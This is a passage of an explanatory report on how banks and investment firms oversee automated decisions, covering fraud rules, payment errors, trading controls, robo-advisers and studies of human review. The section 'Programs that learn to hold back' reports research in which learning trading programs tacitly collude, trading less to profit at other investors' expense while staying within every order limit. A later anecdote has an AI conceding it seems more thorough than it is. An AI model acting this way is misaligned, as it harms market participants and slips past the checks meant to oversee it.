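People can also control the rules that decide which payments the software stops. The Financial Stability Board describes how the bank whose fraud losses fell by over 20% built an agent to propose such rules before the fall. The bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and customers' activity in its digital channels. Its own staff built the agent in three months, and the agent has since helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Because the bank processes millions of payments a day, it would need hundreds of analysts to review every alert at the first detector's error rates, but its fraud team can realistically read every proposed rule.

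An analyst can also test a rule before it affects anyone. Say the agent proposes blocking all transfers above £5,000 to an account that the customer has never paid before. She runs the rule on last month's payments and finds that it would have stopped 40 frauds and 3,000 honest transfers. She can narrow it to accounts less than a month old and run it again. Her decision affects thousands of customers, so it is worth an hour of her time.

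However, past payments are a poor test of a rule meant to stop a new fraud, and customers lose money while the bank waits for approval. The bank could apply an urgent rule immediately and let it expire after a day unless an analyst approves it. The Board's final guidance of October 2026 leaves room for this, because the Board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA. One trigger could be the number of honest customers a rule would have stopped last month.

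The Board does not report how many proposed rules the analysts have rejected or changed, so it is hard to know how much difference their approval makes.

### Three approvals and $900 million

Approval can do little to prevent a mistaken payment. On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $900 million of its own money. According to Choate (2022), a law firm's account of the case, the payment included the full principal of the loan as well as the interest.

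Three people had approved the transaction. Citibank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of Revlon's whole loan and then redirected the principal to an internal account. This required changing three settings. An employee of a contractor in India changed only one, a colleague there checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in the United States approved it. All three believed that one setting was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount, and they expected some money to leave.

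This was the maker-checker rule with an extra checker, and it failed because all three people shared a false belief about the software. A fourth approver with the same belief would have signed too. Approvers may also stop looking closely when nearly everything they see is correct, but this mistake could have got through even if everyone had been careful. A simple automatic check would probably have caught it by holding the payment if the amount leaving the bank was more than, say, twice the amount due that day. The Board's draft lists the assumption that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that can undermine it.

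Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of asset managers kept more than $500 million. According to Lincoln Daily News, they argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed and had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake. On 16 February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for them under a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a real debt.

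On 8 September 2022, the federal appeals court for New York overturned that judgment by three votes to none. Judge Pierre Leval called the lower court's result a "huge windfall" for the lenders (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*). The debt was not due for another three years, and Revlon was in financial trouble. Haynes Boone's *The Return of Normalcy in Revlon Case* quotes the court's view that a reasonably prudent investor would have made enquiries and discovered the mistake.

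The two courts disagreed about how far a recipient may assume that a bank meant to send a payment. The asset managers took a payment of that size from Citibank as good evidence that it was intentional, and three people had approved it. The appeals court expected the recipients to do some checking. Citibank got its money back only after two years of litigation.

### Machine-led identity checks and the bunq case

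Before a bank can monitor a customer's payments, it has to establish who the customer is through "know your customer" checks. Software can do much of this. The Board describes a digital bank that looks for mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, by comparing a new applicant's photograph with those of existing customers and checking for suspicious backgrounds in the pictures. If ten applicants with different names all took their pictures in front of the same wall, one person may be controlling all ten accounts. But the applicants may also be students in the same hall of residence, so the bank should respond to a match like this by asking questions rather than refusing anyone automatically.

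In May 2026, Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority said that the technology to automate these checks fully already exists, but he wanted banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", according to the trade publication Insurance Journal. His colleague Ruta Merkeviciute said false positives in areas such as fraud detection were part of the reason, and the base rates support her concern. But a person who only watches the system will not notice a false positive unless somebody complains or the bank checks a sample, so the minimum should probably include a complaints route and regular sampling.

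A Dutch court has ruled on how far a bank may rely on software for its checks on customers. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose of its relationship with a customer before the relationship begins. Most banks ask the customer, but the online bank bunq did not ask its ordinary retail customers, according to *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. It had used data analysis and AI to build a "regular user profile" and assumed that new customers would fit it. If a customer's payments later departed from the profile, bunq asked questions and, where necessary, changed their profile.

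In July 2019, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), ordered bunq to change its procedures. DNB objected that bunq worked out the purpose of an account only after monitoring had begun. It also argued that a bank that gives all its retail customers the same profile cannot tell what is unusual for any one of them.

On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal rejected both objections. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* reports that, according to the tribunal, the law sets only general standards and leaves the screening method to each bank. A reasoned assumption was enough if bunq could use it to assess the risk. Bird & Bird add that payments are usually a more accurate guide than what customers say beforehand. That seems right, since a money launderer is unlikely to state his real purpose on a form. But he can also learn what a regular user's payments look like and make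 his own fit that pattern.

The tribunal also ruled partly against bunq, agreeing that it had failed to investigate the source of some customers' money and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, such as ministers, who carry a higher risk of corruption. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds that bunq failed to establish who ultimately owned some corporate customers. The central bank did not oppose machine learning in general. According to a 2022 letter from the finance ministry's Directie Financiële Markten, the central bank wanted to give banks more room to use the technology for rating customers' risk and monitoring transactions, with safeguards for privacy and transparency and against discrimination.

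A later dispute concerned what bunq did with its alerts. The central bank selected 26 customer files and asked for every alert and transaction from January 2021 to May 2022. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision to fine bunq, records that almost all of the files lacked information, including the reason for an alert and why bunq had closed it. In some high-risk files bunq had investigated alerts too little or not at all, and it could not show why it had reported one transaction and not a similar one.

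In May 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million over four of the files. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) notes that bunq had by then completed a repair programme. The central bank rejected bunq's objection to the fine in October 2025, and bunq appealed in November.

The tribunal had accepted the use of software to decide which customers look ordinary. The fine was for poor follow-up after the software found something unusual. More investigators would improve follow-up only if they had time to record why they closed an alert. Some institutions now use generative AI to write up their investigations, which the Board says saves time and makes the reports more consistent. An inspector reading such a report should ask whether a person reached the conclusion before the AI wrote the reasons for it.

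### Losing an account

A bank has strong reasons to close a doubtful account instead of investigating it. Suppose the baker's account makes the bank a profit of £150 a year. Establishing that her large cash deposits come from a Christmas market would take an investigator five hours and cost the bank that whole £150. The bank may also be fined if it keeps an account it should have closed, whereas if it closes a legitimate one, it loses a small customer and never learns of the mistake. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, and it makes wrongful closures very hard to count.

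The problem appears to be real. In 2022, the Dutch finance minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, about a plan to bring together banks and the groups of customers who had trouble getting access to payments. MPs also raised the banks' fear of punishment, asking whether banks could rely on the public prosecutor, too, to accept an approach based on "no fear of getting it wrong".

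How easily a customer can challenge a bank's action depends on what the bank has done. She can often release a blocked card payment herself by replying to a message. For a held transfer, she may have to find an invoice and wait for an analyst. A decision to close her account is much harder to contest, because many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. The bank may therefore give no reason, which leaves her unable to respond to its suspicion.

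She can go to court. An earlier exchange in the Tweede Kamer covered two fast-track cases from 2021 and the question of whether a bank breaks the money-laundering law when a judge orders it to keep a customer. MPs also asked whether a bank could keep such a customer on grounds of fairness without a court order. The minister replied that each institution must assess the risk itself. That leaves the decision with the bank, which gains least from keeping her. A 2014 EU directive gave consumers a right to a basic payment account, except where opening one would breach money-laundering law, but it does not cover a bakery's business account.

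The case for a human decision is therefore much stronger for closing an account than for blocking a payment. There is time for a person to decide, the harm is large, and the customer often knows the fact that would settle the matter. The person who decides should not be the investigator who raised the suspicion, and should read the customer's own explanation as well as the investigator's summary. The bank can keep a report secret and still get that explanation, by asking the baker where the cash came from without saying why. If she has wages to pay on Friday, the bank should let her pay them while it decides, unless the suspicion is serious.

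## What may machines decide in trading and in managing other people's money?

A bank can take a day to decide whether to close an account, but a share order can reach an exchange and be matched with a buyer in less than a thousandth of a second. A large trading firm may send millions of orders a day. People can't approve each one, so they control trading mainly by deciding beforehand what the software may not do. Managing a client's savings is slower and depends on facts about the client that may not be in any database.

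"Algorithmic trading" covers two different decisions, what to trade and how to carry out the trade. Suppose the manager of a pension fund decides to sell 2 million shares in a supermarket chain. An execution algorithm splits the sale into thousands of small orders and spreads them over the day, so that the fund's own selling doesn't push the price down. An investment decision algorithm would choose what to sell instead of the manager.

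### Limits set before trading starts

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that connect directly to an exchange. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker must block orders that would take it or a customer over a preset financial limit, that look like duplicates, or that have an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

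The rule covers orders that a trader types as well as those that software generates. If any electronic system is involved, the checks must be automatic, even when a person entered the order. A broker may rely on human checks only for orders it handles entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket.

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which traders call RTS 6. Its main controls appear below with invented figures, along with two that apply to the whole firm or the whole exchange.

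| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders too far from the market price | Rejects a bid of £12 for a share trading at £10 |
| Maximum order size | Blocks unusually large orders | Rejects any order above £5 million |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations | Stops a program that sends 1,000 a second |
| Repeat throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats | Stops after 50 runs until a named employee restarts it |
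| Exposure cap | Blocks orders that would take total holdings over a limit | Stops buying at £200 million across the firm |
| Kill switch | Cancels all orders that have not yet traded | An employee shuts down a faulty program |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading on the exchange itself | US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% |

Under RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm, and the firm must set limits on its orders and positions before it goes live. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it, and alerts must reach them within five seconds. Each year the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

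ESMA, the EU's markets authority, says that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders at once. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and it can also do harm. For example, if a bank has sold shares to a client and is halfway through buying them, stopping the program leaves the bank exposed to any rise in the price. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

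Exchanges are the last check on automated orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in the FCA's copy, requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to have ways of managing sharp price movements. According to the longer extract from Better Regulation, a legal information service, a venue must also be able to suspend a member. However, an exchange sees only the orders that reach it and cannot know whether a firm meant to send them.

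### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight's router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill them. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

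In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange that was due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

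From about 8:01 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who followed up the first would have had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30.

When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. If an alert had taken five seconds to reach somebody, Knight would have made more than 7,000 trades in that time.

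Senior employees at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits either, so anyone watching had to know them already. As the volume rose, the screen's figures became delayed and inaccurate.

Knight's technologists then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

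Most of the individual orders would have looked normal, so checking the size of each one would have done little to show that the total was wrong. A cap on the whole firm's exposure, or a comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it, could have stopped the trading early, but the SEC found that Knight had neither. A second person checking the eighth server in the days before the market opened could have prevented the loss altogether, but people could do almost nothing in the 45 minutes after it opened.

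Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders.

### The $444 billion basket

Less than two years after the mistaken Revlon payment, another Citigroup business made a very large error, and this time a person started it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes it minute by minute.

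On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset a client's trade. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system. The form had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

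The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because market data was missing, it displayed a message that the value was unavailable. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final box then showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

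An execution algorithm began to sell the shares gradually, on a schedule that ran to the end of the day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. At 9:07 the trader noticed that the desk's risk figures were wrong, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. The bank lost $48 million.

| What happened to the order | Value |
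|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused it because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it | $24.6 billion |
| The bank sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

Neither the warnings that the trader could dismiss nor the two monitoring teams stopped the order. The first team's staff were on leave, and the colleagues covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, the covering staff called other desks and read the news to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

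The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The London desk, like Knight, limited the individual parts but not the total. Its hard block was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could total up to $698 billion.

Staff had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. They had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it for two years. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the error. The two regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in total, and the Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018.

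### Which limits a trader should be able to override

Banks have reason to use soft blocks, because some very large trades are genuine, and a bank that cannot complete one may be exposed to a falling market while it tries to get the block lifted. A threshold low enough to catch most mistakes will also interrupt many ordinary trades, so traders learn to click past the warnings.

A hard block can be useful even if its limit is imprecise. The New York desk's limit was $4 billion, about 70 times the $58 million the London trader meant to sell, so it would hardly ever have stopped a genuine trade of that kind. It would still have stopped the mistaken order, which was 111 times the limit. But if the trader had added a single zero and tried to sell $580 million, the order would have passed under the limit, and the bank would again have depended on the warnings.

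RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, which makes this a maker-checker rule for large orders. Requiring the trader to retype the total would be cheaper, and would probably have worked better on 2 May than the 711 lines of text.

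The most valuable human decisions at both firms were about where to set a limit, what it should measure and when to review it. People make these decisions on quiet days, and good ones go unnoticed.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Order limits catch programs that trade too much. They do nothing about programs that earn more by all trading too little.

Suppose two funds each discover that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and the price rises by £1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. If they compete, each will buy about 3,333 shares and make £11,111. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises less and each makes £12,500. One could then cheat by buying 3,750 shares to earn £14,063, leaving the other with £9,375. But if the other fund responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheat loses £2,778 of future profit to gain £1,563. Both funds therefore have a reason to keep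 holding back, provided each can tell from the price when the other has cheated.

Human traders would normally need to talk to each other to collude, and that would be illegal. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could collude without communicating. They built a simulated market in which several programs receive private information about an asset's value and trade on it repeatedly. Other simulated investors also trade, some of them at random, and a dealer sets the price.

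The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating how profitable each order size was in each situation. It usually chose the size with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and adjusted the estimate after each result. The programs had no information about whom they were trading against and could not communicate. They still learned to place smaller orders and made more profit than competing traders would have.

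Dou and colleagues found that this happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, so that prices revealed a lot, the programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a sharp one. This has the same effect as the threat in the example, although nobody had programmed one.

Where prices were too noisy for that, the programs held back from placing large orders because of a flaw in how they learned. Luck can make a large order gain or lose a lot. If one does badly, the program lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. If one does well by luck, the program places more of them and the estimate soon falls back to a realistic level. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research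 on how markets work, notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

Other investors pay for the programs' profits. In the example, the people who sell to the two funds receive £105 instead of £106.67 for a share worth £110, and the price is a less accurate guide to the true value. Yet every order is small and well within its limits. A risk manager who reviewed the orders would see a profitable program and find nothing wrong.

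Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues deny any agreement or intent. Brown has a fair point about the word, and a court might well agree, since Dou and colleagues acknowledge that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent. But the people who sold at £105 got the same price whether or not the trading counts as collusion.

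A better reason for doubt is that the evidence comes from simulations with simple programs, few competitors and rules that never change. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more advanced learning method, though for two firms setting product prices rather than trading shares. The programs could reach high, collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of the simulations they had learned punishments that made cheating unprofitable. That many rounds would take 137 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day and about 14 hours for a program that trades every second, though a real market is unlikely to stay the same long enough for the comparison to be exact.

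A firm could test for the problem before using a learning program by running several copies against each other and checking whether they trade less than competitors should. Once the programs are live, only an exchange or a regulator can see several firms' orders together.

### What large firms let AI trade in late 2026

Investment firms have used machine learning for years. The Financial Stability Board lists systematic trading firms, which trade by rules and models, among the early adopters, for uses including high-frequency trading and volatility forecasts. Firms give newer language models much less freedom. According to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide on trades by itself. Similarly, few firms in the UK survey expected agents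 to execute trades within a year.

A firm's claim that people are in charge of its investments depends on what it calls AI and what it calls a decision. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Bridgewater, a hedge fund manager, was starting a fund of about $2 billion that would use machine learning as the main basis for its decisions. A manager who sets such a fund's limits and approves its general approach can truthfully say that people are in charge, even if no person chooses the trades.

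Firms are moving faster in research. Some investment teams at Citadel, another hedge fund manager, have built AI versions of themselves that carry out research independently, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas, not to form them. Greg Bond, chief investment officer of Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff become too dependent on AI output. A fund manager who reads a fluent AI report before forming a view may be closer to approving a decision than making one, whatever the firm's policy.

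Goldman Sachs has not settled how far to automate trading. Chris Churchman, who runs its digital platform for institutional clients, said that the bank could certainly automate the price quotes that junior traders give to clients. HotNews.ro's *Un important bancher explică paradoxul cu care se confruntă Wall Street*, which relays CNBC's report of his remarks on the bank's podcast, adds his worry that the bank might then end up without senior traders who understand those quotes, because juniors learn by giving them under supervision. He also said that he kept pressing the bank's AI about its work until it answered that it was better at seeming thorough than at being thorough. Realtid's *Goldman Sachs-chef varnar för dummare bankanställda* reports his view that people should keep control of decisions that are high-risk and very uncertain.

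### Advice that fits the client

A firm that trades with its own money bears most of its losses, but when an adviser makes a mistake, the client bears the loss, so the law gives advisers extra duties. Their advice must be suitable, meaning it fits the client's aims, finances and ability to bear a loss. In the United States, registered investment advisers also have a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. These duties apply whether the advice comes from a person or a program.

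A robo-adviser is a program that recommends or manages investments with little or no human involvement. The client typically answers a dozen questions about age, income, plans and attitude to losses. The program then assigns a mix of funds and buys and sells to maintain it. Suppose the baker is 38, has £40,000 of savings and says she can tolerate losses. A program might sensibly put most of the money into shares. But that would be a bad choice if she needs the money in ten months to renew the lease on her shop, and the program can account for this only if its questions cover it.

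D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered to clients who picked their own shares. The tool calculated a better-balanced portfolio from a client's holdings and proposed the trades, which the client could accept with a click. To separate the tool's effect from differences between clients who choose such a tool and those who don't, the researchers compared clients who answered the brokerage's promotional calls and tried the tool with clients who did not answer.

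Clients who had owned only a few different shares gained the most. Their portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and performed better. Clients who already owned more than ten shares gained much less and traded more, which costs money. The tool also reduced some common mistakes in every group, such as selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. Because the clients had to approve the trades, the study is better evidence for automated recommendations than for full automation. It also provides little evidence about suitability, since the tool improved the balance of a portfolio without assessing whether the client should own shares at all.

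Human advisers do not set an especially high standard. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined the personal investments of thousands of Canadian advisers. The advisers traded too often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds, just as their clients did. They apparently gave poor advice because they believed in it. Disclosing conflicts of interest would not correct these mistakes, but a simple program would avoid them.

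Software can therefore choose and maintain the portfolio for most savers with ordinary needs. A human adviser is most useful at the start, to find out about the lease, and after an event such as a divorce or redundancy that makes the client's original answers wrong. Some clients also need somebody to talk them out of selling everything after a crash, though the Indian study does not show whether a person does this better than a well-timed message.

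### Analysts with and against a machine

Choosing individual shares is harder than balancing a portfolio. Analysts do much of this work by studying companies and forecasting their share prices. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst from machine-learning models. They gave it company reports, industry trends and economic data, and compared its forecasts of share prices a year ahead with those of professional analysts.

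The AI beat the professionals in a little over half of the comparisons. It did best when there was a lot of public information to process. People did better when a company's value depended on assets that are hard to measure, such as patents and brands, or when the company was in financial distress. This resembles the evidence from lending, where staff could add something when a file held little information but did worse than software when it held a lot.

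Forecasts that combined the work of human analysts and an AI were better than either alone and had far fewer extreme errors. The researchers combined them by feeding the analysts' forecasts into the model, which calculated how much weight to give each, rather than by having analysts review and change the AI's answer. The result is good evidence that human analysts know something useful, but it doesn't support giving them the final decision, which is the arrangement that most investment firms describe. The AI was also built before language models could read a company's reports as an analyst does, so the human advantage with patents and brands may have shrunk since.

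### Two cases of people behind the model

A firm can have a financial interest in what its robo-adviser recommends. In June 2022 the SEC settled a case against three subsidiaries of the US broker Charles Schwab over its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Schwab advertised that it charged no advisory fee and told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of their portfolio to keep in cash. The cash share ranged from 6% to 29.4%.

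Schwab's own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would make clients earn less for the same risk. Schwab's bank lent out the cash at a higher rate than it paid the clients. For example, a client with $50,000 who holds a tenth of it in cash at 0.2% while the rest earns 5% gives up $240 a year, as much as an advisory fee of 0.48%. The SEC's enforcement director said the amount of cash really depended on how much money the company wanted to make. The subsidiaries paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

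The software did what its owners intended. A reviewer who compared each portfolio with the method would have approved them all, because the conflict of interest was in the method itself. A human adviser who pushes clients to hold cash may hesitate over a particular widow or student, but a program applies the same choice to every account. Someone independent of the people who profit needs to examine how the firm chose its assumptions. This is a human-in-command task, and it is more important than checking portfolios.

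In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, an investment manager that relies on computer models to choose trades. By March 2019 its employees had recognised weaknesses that could harm clients, including letting too many staff change the models' settings. The firm did not fix these until August 2023. In the meantime one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, so Two Sigma made trades for clients that it otherwise would not have made.

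Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money and agreed to pay a $90 million penalty. In September 2025 US prosecutors charged a former researcher with fraud. They alleged he altered the models to make his work look more valuable and so increase his pay.

Clients who pay for a model want protection from one person's whims, yet at Two Sigma one person could change the model without approval. A rule requiring a second employee to approve every change would have helped there and with Knight's eighth server. RTS 6 already requires firms that trade by algorithm to record who made each material software change and who approved it, but the record is of little use if staff can bypass it.

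### Investors who ask a chatbot

Many people now get investment ideas from general-purpose chatbots, which have no suitability questionnaire and no duty to the user. In October 2026 the FCA reported that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing, according to The Paypers (2026). Only 40% of consumers understood that they have no recourse after acting on a chatbot's advice. The FCA has asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers. Dagens PS's *Bankjätten varnar* reports that Sweden's financial regulator has also warned people against trusting AI's investment advice.

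The first figure doesn't show that these investors are worse off. Asking a chatbot to explain what a bond is may well prevent a mistake, and somebody with £2,000 would often have to rely on a friend or a video instead, since few human advisers would take such a small client. Asking it what to buy is riskier. A chatbot could ask the baker about her lease, perhaps more patiently than an adviser would, but nobody has required it to. The investor makes the final decision, so on paper humans have more control here than anywhere else in investing, but that control belongs to the person who knows least about the product.

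An investor can click past a disclaimer as easily as the Citigroup trader clicked past a soft block. A more useful safeguard would be for the chatbot, before naming any investment, to ask when the user will need the money and how much they could afford to lose.

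## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Three people approved Citibank's $900 million payment, and less than two years later a trader at the same group clicked past hundreds of warnings. Such cases are a biased sample that makes human review look less effective than it is, because an approver who stops a bad payment never appears in a court judgment. To judge review, a firm has to know how often its reviewers correct the software's mistakes and how often they change its correct answers.

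### When review adds errors

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of its right decisions that she changes to wrong ones. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 of them wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% corrects 120 and leaves 180. If her wrongful override rate is 2%, she also spoils 194 of the 9,700 right decisions. The lender ends up with

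180 + 194 = 374

errors, which is 74 more than it would have had without her.

A 2% error rate sounds careful. It does so much damage because the software makes 32 right decisions for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to spoil a decision than to rescue one. If W is the number of wrong decisions, R the number of right ones, c the catch rate and f the wrongful override rate, review reduces errors only when

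c × W > f × R

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of the software's correct decisions would have to catch 65% of its errors just to correct as many mistakes as she introduces. Her review could do more good if the software made more errors.

| Wrong decisions by the software, out of 10,000 | Errors she misses | Right decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 160 | 1,360 |
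| 300 | 180 | 194 | 374 |
| 100 | 60 | 198 | 258 |

A bank that replaces a poor model with a good one but keeps the same review process can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even if she works exactly as she did before.

This calculation counts all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. With 300 errors to find, her review is still worthwhile if the average error she catches does at least 1.6 times as much harm as the average error she introduces. Her manager is unlikely to know how much harm either kind does. He will probably see that she overrode 314 decisions, more than there were errors to find, and conclude that she is thorough.

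### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a loan officer does. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

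One of those experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. Accuracy would fall from 73% to 69% if, for instance, people corrected 40% of the AI's errors and changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI brought a gain of 0.46 where people alone did better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI alone did better than people.

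This is awkward for banks, since the usual reason to automate a decision is that the software makes it better than the staff do.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, covering 420 papers that AI agents found and read (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones and lead to the same conclusion. Peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably missing, and if they perform better alone, the loss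 from adding a person may be larger today.

These averages measure performance on a set task, not whether a refused borrower deserves a hearing. They are a poor guide when the reviewer has facts that the software lacks.

### Risk scores for loans

A closer parallel to lending comes from Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They recruited 732 members of the public online and gave each of them profiles of 40 real borrowers from Lending Club, an American lending company. Participants estimated the chance that each borrower would default and earned more for better estimates. Each estimate scored

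1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 30% for someone who repaid would score 0.91, and an estimate of 50% would score 0.75. Some participants worked alone, while others had help from a model in one of several forms.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The borrower's profile only | 0.757 |
| The profile and the model's prediction | 0.802 |
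| The model's prediction, then the true outcome after each case | 0.779 |
| The model's prediction, but only after making their own | 0.813 |
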